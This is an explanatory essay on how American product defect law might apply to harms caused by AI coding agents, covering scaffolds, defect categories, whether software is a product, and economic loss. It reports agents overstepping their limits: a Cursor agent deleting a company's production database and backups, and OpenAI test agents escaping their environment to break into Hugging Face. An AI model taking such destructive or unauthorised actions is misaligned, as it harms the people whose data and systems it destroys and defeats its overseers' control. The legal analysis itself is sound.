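# Product defect law and the harms caused by AI coding agents

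## What a coding agent is and how product defect law works

Product liability is the branch of American law under which people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the companies that made or sold it. Courts developed it in cases about bottles, cars, vaccines and power tools. A coding agent is a system in which a language model carries out programming tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Because it works on real files and live accounts, it can damage them, and some coding agents have destroyed their users' data. Who has to pay for that depends a good deal on which part of the system failed and whether a court would call the failure a defect.

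### One small task

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test (a short program that checks whether other code gives the right answer), the request goes first to the scaffold, which engineers also call a harness. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, the trained neural network that determines what the agent does next. The scaffold assembles a long text that begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the tool's maker. The text then lists the available tools (operations the model may request, such as reading a file or running the tests), describes the permissions in force, and ends with the developer's own words. The scaffold sends all of it to the model.

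A model returns only text, so to run anything it has to send a request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On each pass, the model produces either a closing message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold executes the request, adds the output to the text it sent before, and queries the model again.

In the first pass on the failing test, the model might request a test run. The scaffold checks whether its permission rules allow that command or require it to ask the developer first, then runs it. The output shows an invoice total that is off by a cent. In the next pass, the model requests the file that calculates totals, and the scaffold returns it. The model then proposes a change to the rounding, and the scaffold writes the change to disk. The tests pass on the next run, and the model writes a message to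 the developer. Because the model retains nothing between passes, the scaffold has to resend the relevant history each time.

The core of a coding agent can be very small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built Ark, a working agent for teaching and research with a central loop of 18 lines of code and a system prompt of 33 lines. Production agents are far bigger and differ a lot from one another. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that some gave the model no tools to call, while one gave it 37.

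Credentials and background processes also matter for liability. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let an agent act on outside services, such as a hosting account or a payment system. A command that would do little damage on a laptop can erase a company's records if the agent has access to a powerful credential. Background processes are the work that the agent's software does outside the visible exchange with the user, such as indexing files, sending usage data, installing updates and deleting old copies. Bolin describes a mild and openly documented example. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows past a set limit, Codex automatically replaces the history with a shorter version. If the shorter version left out an early instruction never to touch the billing folder, the model would continue without it.

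These parts can come from different companies. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that sellers of agents largely get their models from separate providers or adapt open-source ones. Users can connect Codex to any model service that follows the same interface, and they can add outside tools. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so outside tools have to enforce their own limits. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes a loss involving products from three companies. A business called PocketOS lost its production database and the attached backups. The agent was Cursor, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the data.

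### Three kinds of failure

A scaffold bug is an error in the scaffold's own code. For instance, a cleanup routine might misread a space in a folder name and delete the folder above it. The model may have done nothing wrong. Most scaffold bugs are less dramatic. Bolin recounts that an early version of Codex listed outside tools in an inconsistent order, so the system could not reuse earlier computation.

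A model misjudgment is a harmful action that the model chose while the scaffold worked as written. For example, a model that can't get a test to pass might output a command that empties the customer database, and the scaffold runs the command because its rules permit it.

An undisclosed background process is something the agent's software does that the user hasn't been told about. For example, the tool might delete project copies more than a week old every night, with no mention of this on any screen or in the manual.

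Real systems don't fit these definitions neatly. While building Ark, Valente noticed that the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read. The scaffold was running as written, so these proposals count as model misjudgments. But the fix was to add a line to the system prompt, which is part of the scaffold. A lawyer for an injured user would argue that the maker could have added the line earlier.

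Evidence is a further problem. Rombaut complains that earlier studies compared agents with different scaffolds and different models, so nobody could tell which had caused the difference in behaviour. A plaintiff whose database was deleted by an agent has the same difficulty and less information. Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code and Cursor because their makers do not publish the relevant source code. A court can order a company to hand over such material, but only after somebody has filed a suit that survives its first challenges.

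### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order one party to compensate another. The usual basis for a tort claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the harm as a result.

How much care is reasonable? American lawyers often answer with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose that a confirmation step before every mass deletion would cost a tool maker $20,000 a year, and would remove a one-in-fifty yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, five times the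 cost of the step, so the maker should have included it. (The figures are invented, and real ones would be much harder to come by.)

Some scholars doubt that negligence can work for AI at all, because nobody can foresee what a given system will do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm, not the precise event. That seems right for coding agents, since any maker could predict that an agent with permission to delete data will sometimes delete the wrong data, even if no maker could predict which command would destroy which database.

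Negligence law has a more serious gap: a company can take every sensible precaution and its agent can still wipe a customer's records. The customer's negligence claim then fails, and the customer bears the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the practising lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In a product case, the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Herbosch stresses that a wrong output from an AI system does not by itself establish a defect.

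### From a wood lathe to three categories of defect

Strict liability for products grew out of frustration with contract law. At Christmas in 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. Two years later he was using it to shape a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay him $65,000. It appealed, arguing that Greenman had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give notice that it had broken its warranty (its promise about the tool's quality).

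Justice Traynor's opinion for the Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963) rejected that argument. A notice rule might suit two merchants, but it made no sense for an injured consumer who had never dealt with the manufacturer. Traynor also held that Greenman did not need a warranty, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The aim was to place the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "powerless to protect themselves". Greenman's evidence would also have supported a finding of carelessness, because his experts testified that the set screws were inadequate and that better ways of fastening the parts existed.

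Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, included the idea in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a CALI online casebook, reprints the text. A business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for physical harm to that person or their property, even if it took all possible care and the victim bought nothing from it. The product must also reach the user "without substantial change", a condition that fits poorly with software that its maker updates every week and its users reconfigure. The vast majority of states adopted section 402A, though by CALI's account most of them dropped the word "unreasonably".

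Section 402A used the single word "defective" for everything that might be wrong with a product, and European law still has a single notion of defect. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of 1998 divided defects into three kinds, and American courts have widely adopted the division. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, as when one bottle in a batch leaves the factory with a crack. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, shared by every copy. It exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is "not reasonably safe" without that design. The third kind, failure to warn, exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe because they were missing or inadequate.

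The choice of defect category can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the owner of a nearly new pickup truck blamed a crash on a rear axle assembly that came apart, and a jury awarded him $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. Without that instruction, they might have found the truck's design defective without the proof of a safer alternative that Texas requires for a design claim. The court added that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect in Texas, so a user there who could show only that a coding agent had deleted the wrong files would probably lose.

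### How strict the categories are

Only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability, because the maker's care is irrelevant once the plaintiff proves that the product departed from its intended design. Writers on AI often describe all product liability as strict, a habit that Herbosch traces to the older Restatement and considers out of date. When a court weighs the risks of a design against the cost of a safer one, it judges reasonableness, much as it would in a negligence case. Courts apply the same standard to failure to warn. Gabison and Xian start from the view that product liability is usually strict, but they also concede that design cases can resemble a negligence inquiry.

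Some courts use the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the rival risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer alternative would have been worth its cost. Herbosch regards the consumer-expectations test as somewhat stricter because the plaintiff need not show negligence in the design, although a maker can lower expectations by being frank about what the product gets wrong.

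Which test applies depends on the state, because tort law is mostly state law and a Restatement binds no court until that court or a legislature adopts its rule. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. Minnesota has not adopted every rule in the Restatement (Third), but *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* says it can no longer be seriously denied that negligence principles control design and warning cases there. The same deleted database could therefore support a good claim in one state and a poor one in another, even if both states treat software as a product, which is a separate dispute.

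Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) that courts applying current law are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

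### No ruling yet on a coding agent

As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have applied the three defect categories to a coding agent. The prominent lawsuits about the conduct of AI agents rely on other areas of law. Most arose from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models.

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on state statutes about data access and fraud, and wants an injunction, a court order against further intrusions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined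 in November, invokes the same competition statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate suit on 16 November. He likens OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance and seeks changes in its practices and financial penalties (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

These claims have been filed, but no judge has ruled on their merits. They would be an unusual test of defect law because the Restatement (Third) covers businesses that sell or distribute a defective product, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own testing environment, not being used by a customer. A suit by a developer whose purchased coding agent erased a database would be a far more direct test. In California, that developer would be helped by a 2025 statute that, as Lotz notes, prevents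 defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The developer would still have to prove a defect, carelessness or some other legal wrong.

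## Whether a coding agent is a product

A developer who sues under product defect law over a deleted database must first show that the coding agent is a product. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes other items, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. It excludes services, even commercial ones.

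Software fits this definition badly. Judges have classified it by asking whether it is tangible, whether the company supplied a product or a service, and whether the harm came from what the software did or from information it conveyed.

### Tangible goods and things like them

For decades, a product claim usually failed if the thing at issue was intangible. Berbari and Laws's *From Code to Courtroom* cites a federal court in Kentucky that threw out a product claim over video games in 2000 on the ground that thoughts, ideas and expressive content are not products. Some states require tangibility by statute. Tennessee's product liability act covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's requires tangible personal property. A coding agent usually runs partly on the user's laptop and partly on the vendor's servers, so a user in either state could lose before the court considers whether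 the agent was defective.

The difficulty disappears when the software comes inside a physical object that is plainly a product, such as a car. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes a case against Tesla over a fatal crash in which the car was driving on Autopilot. A federal judge in Florida found enough evidence of a defect in the software for the claim to go to trial. Coding agents don't come inside a physical object, so the difficulty remains for them.

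Plaintiffs therefore rely on the second sentence of section 19. In 2023 a federal judge in California used it in a large group of cases about social media addiction among teenagers. The companies argued that their platforms were services and so outside product law. The judge examined the apps feature by feature instead of classifying each one as a whole, looking at age checks, screen-time limits and the obstacles to deleting an account. She found that several of these features could plausibly count as products because they worked like ordinary consumer goods. A judge who followed her method in a coding agent case would look separately at the approval screen, the permission rules and the backup settings, which would help a plaintiff who can identify the feature that failed.

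### Products and services

Courts have classed Amazon's website and Airbnb's booking platform as services, and the vendor of a coding agent could argue that its agent is one too. Customers typically pay by the month or by usage, the model runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can change it overnight. An agent also does the work of a hired programmer, who provides a service and whose clients sue for breach of contract or negligence when they have a complaint.

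Plaintiffs can respond with *Doe v. Lyft* (2024). A passenger alleged that Lyft's app had approved a driver whose face did not match his licence photograph, and that the driver then assaulted her. A federal judge in Kansas accepted that Lyft provides a ride service but held that its app could still be a product, O'Neill and Damsky report.

The notes to section 19 suggest a similar division by pointing to the law of sales, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. A coding agent reaches every customer in roughly the same form, but it writes code to each customer's request. So the agent might be a product even if its code resembles custom work.

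O'Neill and Damsky list six states where they say courts have already treated software as a product: Texas, California, Kansas, Florida, Missouri and South Carolina. The list is weaker than it looks because the Texas case concerned synthetic stucco on houses, and the California, Kansas and Florida rulings came from federal trial judges, whose readings of state law do not bind state courts.

### Function and information

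The distinction between function and information goes back to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked, and they sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished the physical book, which could be a product, from the ideas in it, which could not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them.

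Earlier rulings had treated aeronautical charts as products, so the judges had to explain why a mushroom guide was different. They reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use one. They also remarked in passing that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

Lawyers still cite that sentence, although the outcome of the case did not depend on it and it binds no court. The sentence also fits some failures of a coding agent better than others. A cleanup routine that deletes the wrong folder has clearly failed to do what its programmers designed it to do. When the failure is a misjudgment by the model, it is much harder to say what result anyone designed it to produce.

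*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) applied the distinction to an algorithm. New Jersey judges used a scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the score, blaming the score for the release of a man accused of murdering her son. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the score was not a product because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because it consisted of information and recommendations, which are neither tangible property nor similar to it. Like the judges in *Winter*, the court worried about free speech. The opinion is non-precedential, so later panels need not follow it.

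*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further in the plaintiff's favour. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A product claim could therefore rest on the app's failure to check ages and its lack of any way to screen out indecent material, but not on the characters' remarks.

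But any harm to the boy came from conversations. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's answer that these conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning can cover many kinds of harm. The mushroom eaters could have said that their injuries were only possible because the publisher had no fact-checking step. A commentary by AEI, a Washington think tank, objected to the defective-product framing and pointed to the words the chatbot sent just before the boy died. The objection is fair, since a lawyer can describe almost any harmful output as a missing safeguard.

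No appeals court will review *Garcia*, because the judge declined to certify an early appeal and the parties settled before she reached the merits. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. McWaters and Stubblefield write that the court agreed the app was a product, while Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) describes the question as still open. The narrower reading, that the app could be a product on the facts alleged, is safer because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true.

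### Rulings since *Garcia*

Since then, no court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot or an AI agent is a product. The biggest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a single court is handling a dozen suits against OpenAI together under the 3 February order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination is a way of managing cases, and neither it nor the title of the cases decides whether ChatGPT is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into both when they take them as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace product claims against AI.

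AI companies still dispute that their systems are products. In a California case over another suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's outputs are dynamic and so unsuitable for product claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The maker of a coding agent would surely make Google's argument too. That argument has some force against claims about the model, whose output varies from run to run, but very little against claims about the scaffold, which is ordinary code.

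California's state courts have also been less receptive to product claims than the federal judge who went through the social media apps feature by feature. In parallel state cases, a judge held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but let the negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should extend product liability to platforms, acknowledges that the trial court would not do so. One of the state cases reached a jury in March 2026, and the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. A developer who fails to show that a coding agent is a product can likewise still sue for negligence.

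### Suggestions, commands and unread code

A developer might ask a coding agent how to clear out old log files, then copy the command it prints into a terminal and run it. If the command deletes too much, the agent's maker can rely on *Winter*, because it supplied written advice that the reader acted on. If the scaffold runs the same command itself, the text operates a machine and nobody has read it as advice.

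In *Rodgers*, a New Jersey judge saw the risk score and then decided whether to release the defendant. In *Lyft*, according to the passenger, the company's software approved the driver itself. An agent that executes its own commands is much closer to Lyft's software. The free-speech objection to strict liability is also weaker for such an agent. Strict liability might deter people from writing mushroom guides, but a delete command doesn't seem to communicate an idea to anyone. The objection is weaker still for scaffold bugs and undisclosed background processes, because a cleanup routine communicates nothing to the user.

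The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes law professor Robin Feldman, who asks whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers or participants. An agent with permission to run commands is a participant. Calling it an "adviser" could weaken a plaintiff's argument that it is a product, because human advisers sell services.

Much of what a coding agent produces is harder to classify. Suppose the agent proposes 400 lines of new code, the developer clicks "approve" without reading them, and a month later the code deletes several thousand customer accounts. The maker would argue that it offered text for review and the developer adopted it. A careless reader of a mushroom guide has no better claim than a careful one, so the developer's failure to read the code should make no difference.

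The developer has a better reply than the mushroom eaters had in *Winter*. That case protects ideas on their way to a reader, but this code went from the model to the disk and then to a live server, where it ran, without conveying an idea to anyone. Even if the developer had read the code, it might still have counted as a product. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, even though pilots read them, because pilots rely on them as they would on an instrument. And if clicking "approve" were enough to turn a product into information, any company could avoid product law by adding a button. The developer's carelessness matters later, in deciding how to share the blame.

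The developer still faces some risk, because a court could class those 400 lines as custom work and therefore as a service. A well-advised plaintiff would sue over the agent, not the code. The approval screen may have shown a one-line summary in place of the code, or bundled a change to the account database with twenty harmless edits. Every customer receives those features, and under *Garcia* features like these can be defective.

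### Agents that nobody has sold

Even an agent that clearly performs a function is not a product under section 19 unless somebody has distributed it commercially. Section 402A, the older rule, likewise requires a sale. These requirements could matter a great deal in the September 2026 suit over the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face by AI agents, did not bring a product claim. Hugging Face has not sued. The nonprofit has to show an injury of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public.

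The obstacle to a product claim by Hugging Face is that OpenAI had not supplied these agents to anyone. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the matter, but California has let injured bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. When a boiler explodes in a bottling plant and damages the house next door, the neighbour has a claim, but not one about defective bottles. Harm from a company's test of its own unreleased system looks much the same.

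Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI is in the business of selling AI models and that testing is a stage in making them. That answer is harder to sustain if, as the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would then have differed from anything a customer could buy in the respect that mattered, their safeguards. Distribution would not have been an issue if the same attack had come from an agent bought by a customer.

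This gap in product law is substantial. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code covers such incidents, because it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, but it only removes the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The same requirement weakens some of the more ambitious proposals for using product law. O'Neill and Damsky imagine a health insurer whose in-house AI wrongly refuses to authorise an urgent heart procedure, and the patient then dies. They propose suing the insurer for a defective product. But they list "the sale of a product" among the things a plaintiff must prove, and the insurer never sold the software it used to administer its policies. A hosting company that used its own coding agent to maintain customers' servers could also argue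 that it never sold the agent.

It is less clear whether free software is a product. Many coding agents are open source and free to download. A company that gives away its scaffold to sell access to its model is probably distributing the scaffold commercially, but a volunteer who posts a scaffold online and earns nothing from it probably isn't. The first reason in *Rodgers* would help the volunteer.

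### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle most of this by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. Berbari and Laws summarise its definition as covering software, tools and applications that use algorithms or machine learning to make or help make decisions, whether they stand alone or form part of something larger. That definition easily fits a coding agent. The bill would let individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court within four years. A developer in Ohio or Tennessee could then bring a federal claim despite the narrow wording of the state's own act. According to Arnold & Porter, both developers and deployers could face claims based on negligent design, failure to warn or strict liability.

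The firm called the bill's passage uncertain in February 2026, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. If the bill has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The American Law Institute began work in October 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. Like its Restatements, these principles would not bind judges. The European Union has already legislated, and its 2024 Directive counts software as a product however the maker supplies it.

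## Which losses can be recovered

Even if a court accepts that a coding agent is a product, a developer suing over it must still show that tort law covers the loss. Suppose an agent deletes a database and takes a website down for two days, and the business loses a weekend of sales. Nobody is hurt and no physical property is damaged, so the loss is purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, people normally have to recover such losses in contract rather than tort. A judge can dismiss a claim under this rule based on the complaint alone, so many claims over coding agents could fail before a court considers whether the agent was defective.

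The rule usually bars negligence claims as well as strict liability, so switching to negligence does not avoid it.

### A galloping truck and four supertankers

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965). Seely, who hauled heavy loads for a living, bought a truck that bounced violently, or "galloped". The dealer tried for 11 months to fix it. During that time the brakes failed and the truck overturned. Seely was unhurt, but the repairs cost $5,466.09. He sued for the repair costs, what he had paid towards the truck and his lost profits.

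Seely kept an award of $20,899.84 for his payments on the truck and his lost profits, but only because White, the manufacturer, had promised in writing that the truck was free from defects. Chief Justice Traynor, who had written *Greenman* two years earlier, refused to rest the award on strict liability. He reasoned that a manufacturer can fairly be held to a standard of safety, but not to a level of performance in the buyer's business unless it agreed to one. The truck's next owner drove it 82,000 miles without unusual difficulty, so it had probably been unsuited to Seely's work. Because manufacturers cannot disclaim strict liability, Traynor feared that applying it to business losses would expose them to damages "of unknown and unlimited scope".

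Traynor accepted that strict liability covers physical damage to property. Seely lost his claim for the repairs because the trial court found no proof that the galloping caused the crash.

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered products that damage only themselves. Turbines had malfunctioned on supertankers, and the companies chartering the ships claimed more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. The Court held unanimously that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself, whether it wears out slowly or breaks suddenly. The decision applied maritime law, so it does not bind state courts in cases governed by state law, but the Court adopted an approach similar to *Seely*'s, which most states already followed.

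Justice Blackmun argued that a business can insure against a breakdown, while a bodily injury may overwhelm the victim. A buyer and seller can also bargain over the risk, with the buyer paying less if the seller promises less. Tort claims for lost income have no obvious stopping point, and he wrote that without a limit, contract law "would drown in a sea of tort". If the charterers could recover, so might the companies that subchartered the ships from them, and then the charterers' customers.

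The worry about endless claims applies fully to coding agents, since one deleted database can halt work at a company's customers, and then at their customers. The bargaining argument is weaker because it rests on Blackmun's assumption that commercial parties rarely differ much in bargaining power. That is plausible for a shipbuilder ordering turbines, but not for a two-person startup clicking "accept" on a vendor's terms. Traynor had rejected the idea that warranty law is suitable only for parties with equal bargaining power, partly because a trucker could shop around for a truck that met his needs. Shopping around helps the startup only if some vendor offers better terms.

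New Jersey's highest court took a different view in 1965, when it let the buyer of a carpet with unusual lines recover the carpet's lost value from the manufacturer in strict liability. By 1985, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, the New Jersey court had rejected that approach for commercial buyers.

### Whether the user's files are separate property

Section 21 of the Restatement (Third) defines harm to persons or property to include some economic loss. The loss counts if it results from harm to the plaintiff's own person, harm to someone else that interferes with an interest of the plaintiff's that tort law protects, or harm to the plaintiff's property "other than the defective product itself".

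A business can therefore recover lost sales in tort if they result from damage to property other than the defective product. If a defective oven burns down a bakery, the baker can claim the profits lost while the building is out of use, but if the oven just won't heat, the baker has only a contract claim. Similarly, a company whose coding agent has deleted its database can claim in tort for the cost of restoring the files and the sales lost because of the deletion only if the files were property separate from the agent.

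The user's best precedent is *Saratoga v. Martinac*, a 1997 U.S. Supreme Court case about a fishing vessel that caught fire and sank because of a defectively designed hydraulic system. Its first owner had added a skiff, nets and spare parts. The Court treated these additions as "other property", so a later owner could recover for them but not for the ship. A user's files look even more separate than the nets, because they did not come with the agent, the user often created them years earlier, and they may be on another company's server.

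The vendor would argue that the agent and the files form a single system. Courts often treat a product and its components as one thing, because otherwise almost any breakdown would count as damage to other property. In *America Online, Inc. v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance* (2002), a federal court considered complaints that AOL's software had harmed customers' computers. It described the software as a defective component of each computer, so loss of the computer's use was purely economic. By that reasoning, a coding agent becomes part of the laptop it is installed on, and the vendor would argue that the files stored there are part of the laptop too.

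A vendor's argument that the product damaged only itself seems strained for most coding agents, because a user can remove an agent in a minute and still have a working laptop and all the files. The argument is weaker still if the agent used a credential to erase records on a remote server. The vendor has a better case when the agent wrote the deleted code, because the product has then arguably damaged only its own output. In a project that mixes human and generated code, the plaintiff might have to separate the two.

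### How courts have treated lost data

Most of the older rulings favour the vendor. In the Eighth Circuit's *Transport Corporation of America, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation, Inc* (1994), a trucking company bought a computer system for $541,313.38. A disk drive failed about a year later, and the company put its downtime at 33.91 hours. It claimed $473,079.46, of which $4,565 was for lost data and replacement media. The federal appeals court, applying Minnesota law, held that the data was not "other property" because it was integrated into the computer system. The court would have allowed a tort claim if the drive had started a fire that damaged something outside the system.

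The court also noted that the trucking company backed up its data at 2 a.m. every day, which showed that it knew the drive might fail. This mattered because Minnesota courts allowed tort claims only for damage that the parties to a commercial deal would not ordinarily contemplate. The reasoning is awkward for users of coding agents, because careful developers keep backups, and a company should not lose a legal claim because it prepared for an accident.

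A year later the same court applied Missouri law in *Rockport Pharmacy, Inc. v. Digital Simplistics, Inc.* (1995) and overturned a $56,000 negligence verdict for a pharmacy whose computer system had failed. The pharmacy argued that its lost data was other property, but the court treated the loss as commercial. Missouri also allows a claim when a "violent occurrence" ruins the product itself, but the court found that a computer crash did not qualify.

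Boggs defends this line of cases in *Evolution of the economic loss doctrine in information age disputes*. He imagines a drive that sells for $379.95 and earns its manufacturer about $15. If every buyer could sue for the value of lost files, the manufacturer would have to raise the price, and nobody could say in advance what a family's photographs were worth. Buyers can make backups or buy insurance instead.

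The argument is reasonable for storage devices, which all fail eventually. It is less persuasive for an agent that can delete the backups too, as in the PocketOS deletion. The data in the two Eighth Circuit cases was also stored in the system that failed, whereas an agent that erases a database on somebody else's server is closer to a product that starts a fire and damages other property.

A Massachusetts trial judge took a different view of data in February 2026. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reprints long passages from the ruling, *Calvary Design Team v. Wasabi Technologies*. An attacker deleted Calvary's stored data, and Calvary recovered it by paying a ransom, which Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence* puts at $4 million. Calvary sued the company that sold it storage and the consultant that helped overhaul its data centre.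 The defendants relied on cases in which hackers had copied personal data and courts had applied the economic loss rule. The judge distinguished those cases because the owners still had their data, and found that Calvary's complete loss, though temporary, was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage".

A developer whose agent has wiped a database would cite *Calvary* first. But that was one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, the claims were for negligence, not a product defect, and neither defendant disputed that data can be property. A court in Ohio or Tennessee could also accept that files are property but hold that the agent is not a product because it is intangible.

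Insurance rulings give users some further support. Robins Kaplan's *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance* describes a 2000 federal ruling from Arizona that treated the loss of programming information in a brief power outage as physical damage under a business interruption policy. ProgramBusiness' *US District Court Upholds Insurance Claim Following Cyber Attack* describes a later case in which the court upheld a business's claim for lost art files, even though the insurer called them an "intangible asset". But these rulings interpret the wording of insurance policies, so a judge in a tort case need not follow them.

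Losses from downtime are much harder to recover when nothing was deleted. White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* describes a 2025 case brought by the insurer of a car dealership. The dealership could not do business after an attack on its software vendor, CDK Global, left it without access to its software. The federal court dismissed the tort claims, including one for gross negligence, and let only the contract claim continue. The insurer had invoked an exception for professional services such as accounting, but the judge rejected this because CDK "provides software, and software is a product".

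A developer has to call a coding agent a product to use defect law, but doing so can defeat an argument that the vendor owed the higher duty of a professional.

### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

The largest recent test of these rules involved ordinary software. In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, and Delta Air Lines had to cancel 7,000 flights. Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to the Australian outlet 2LT.

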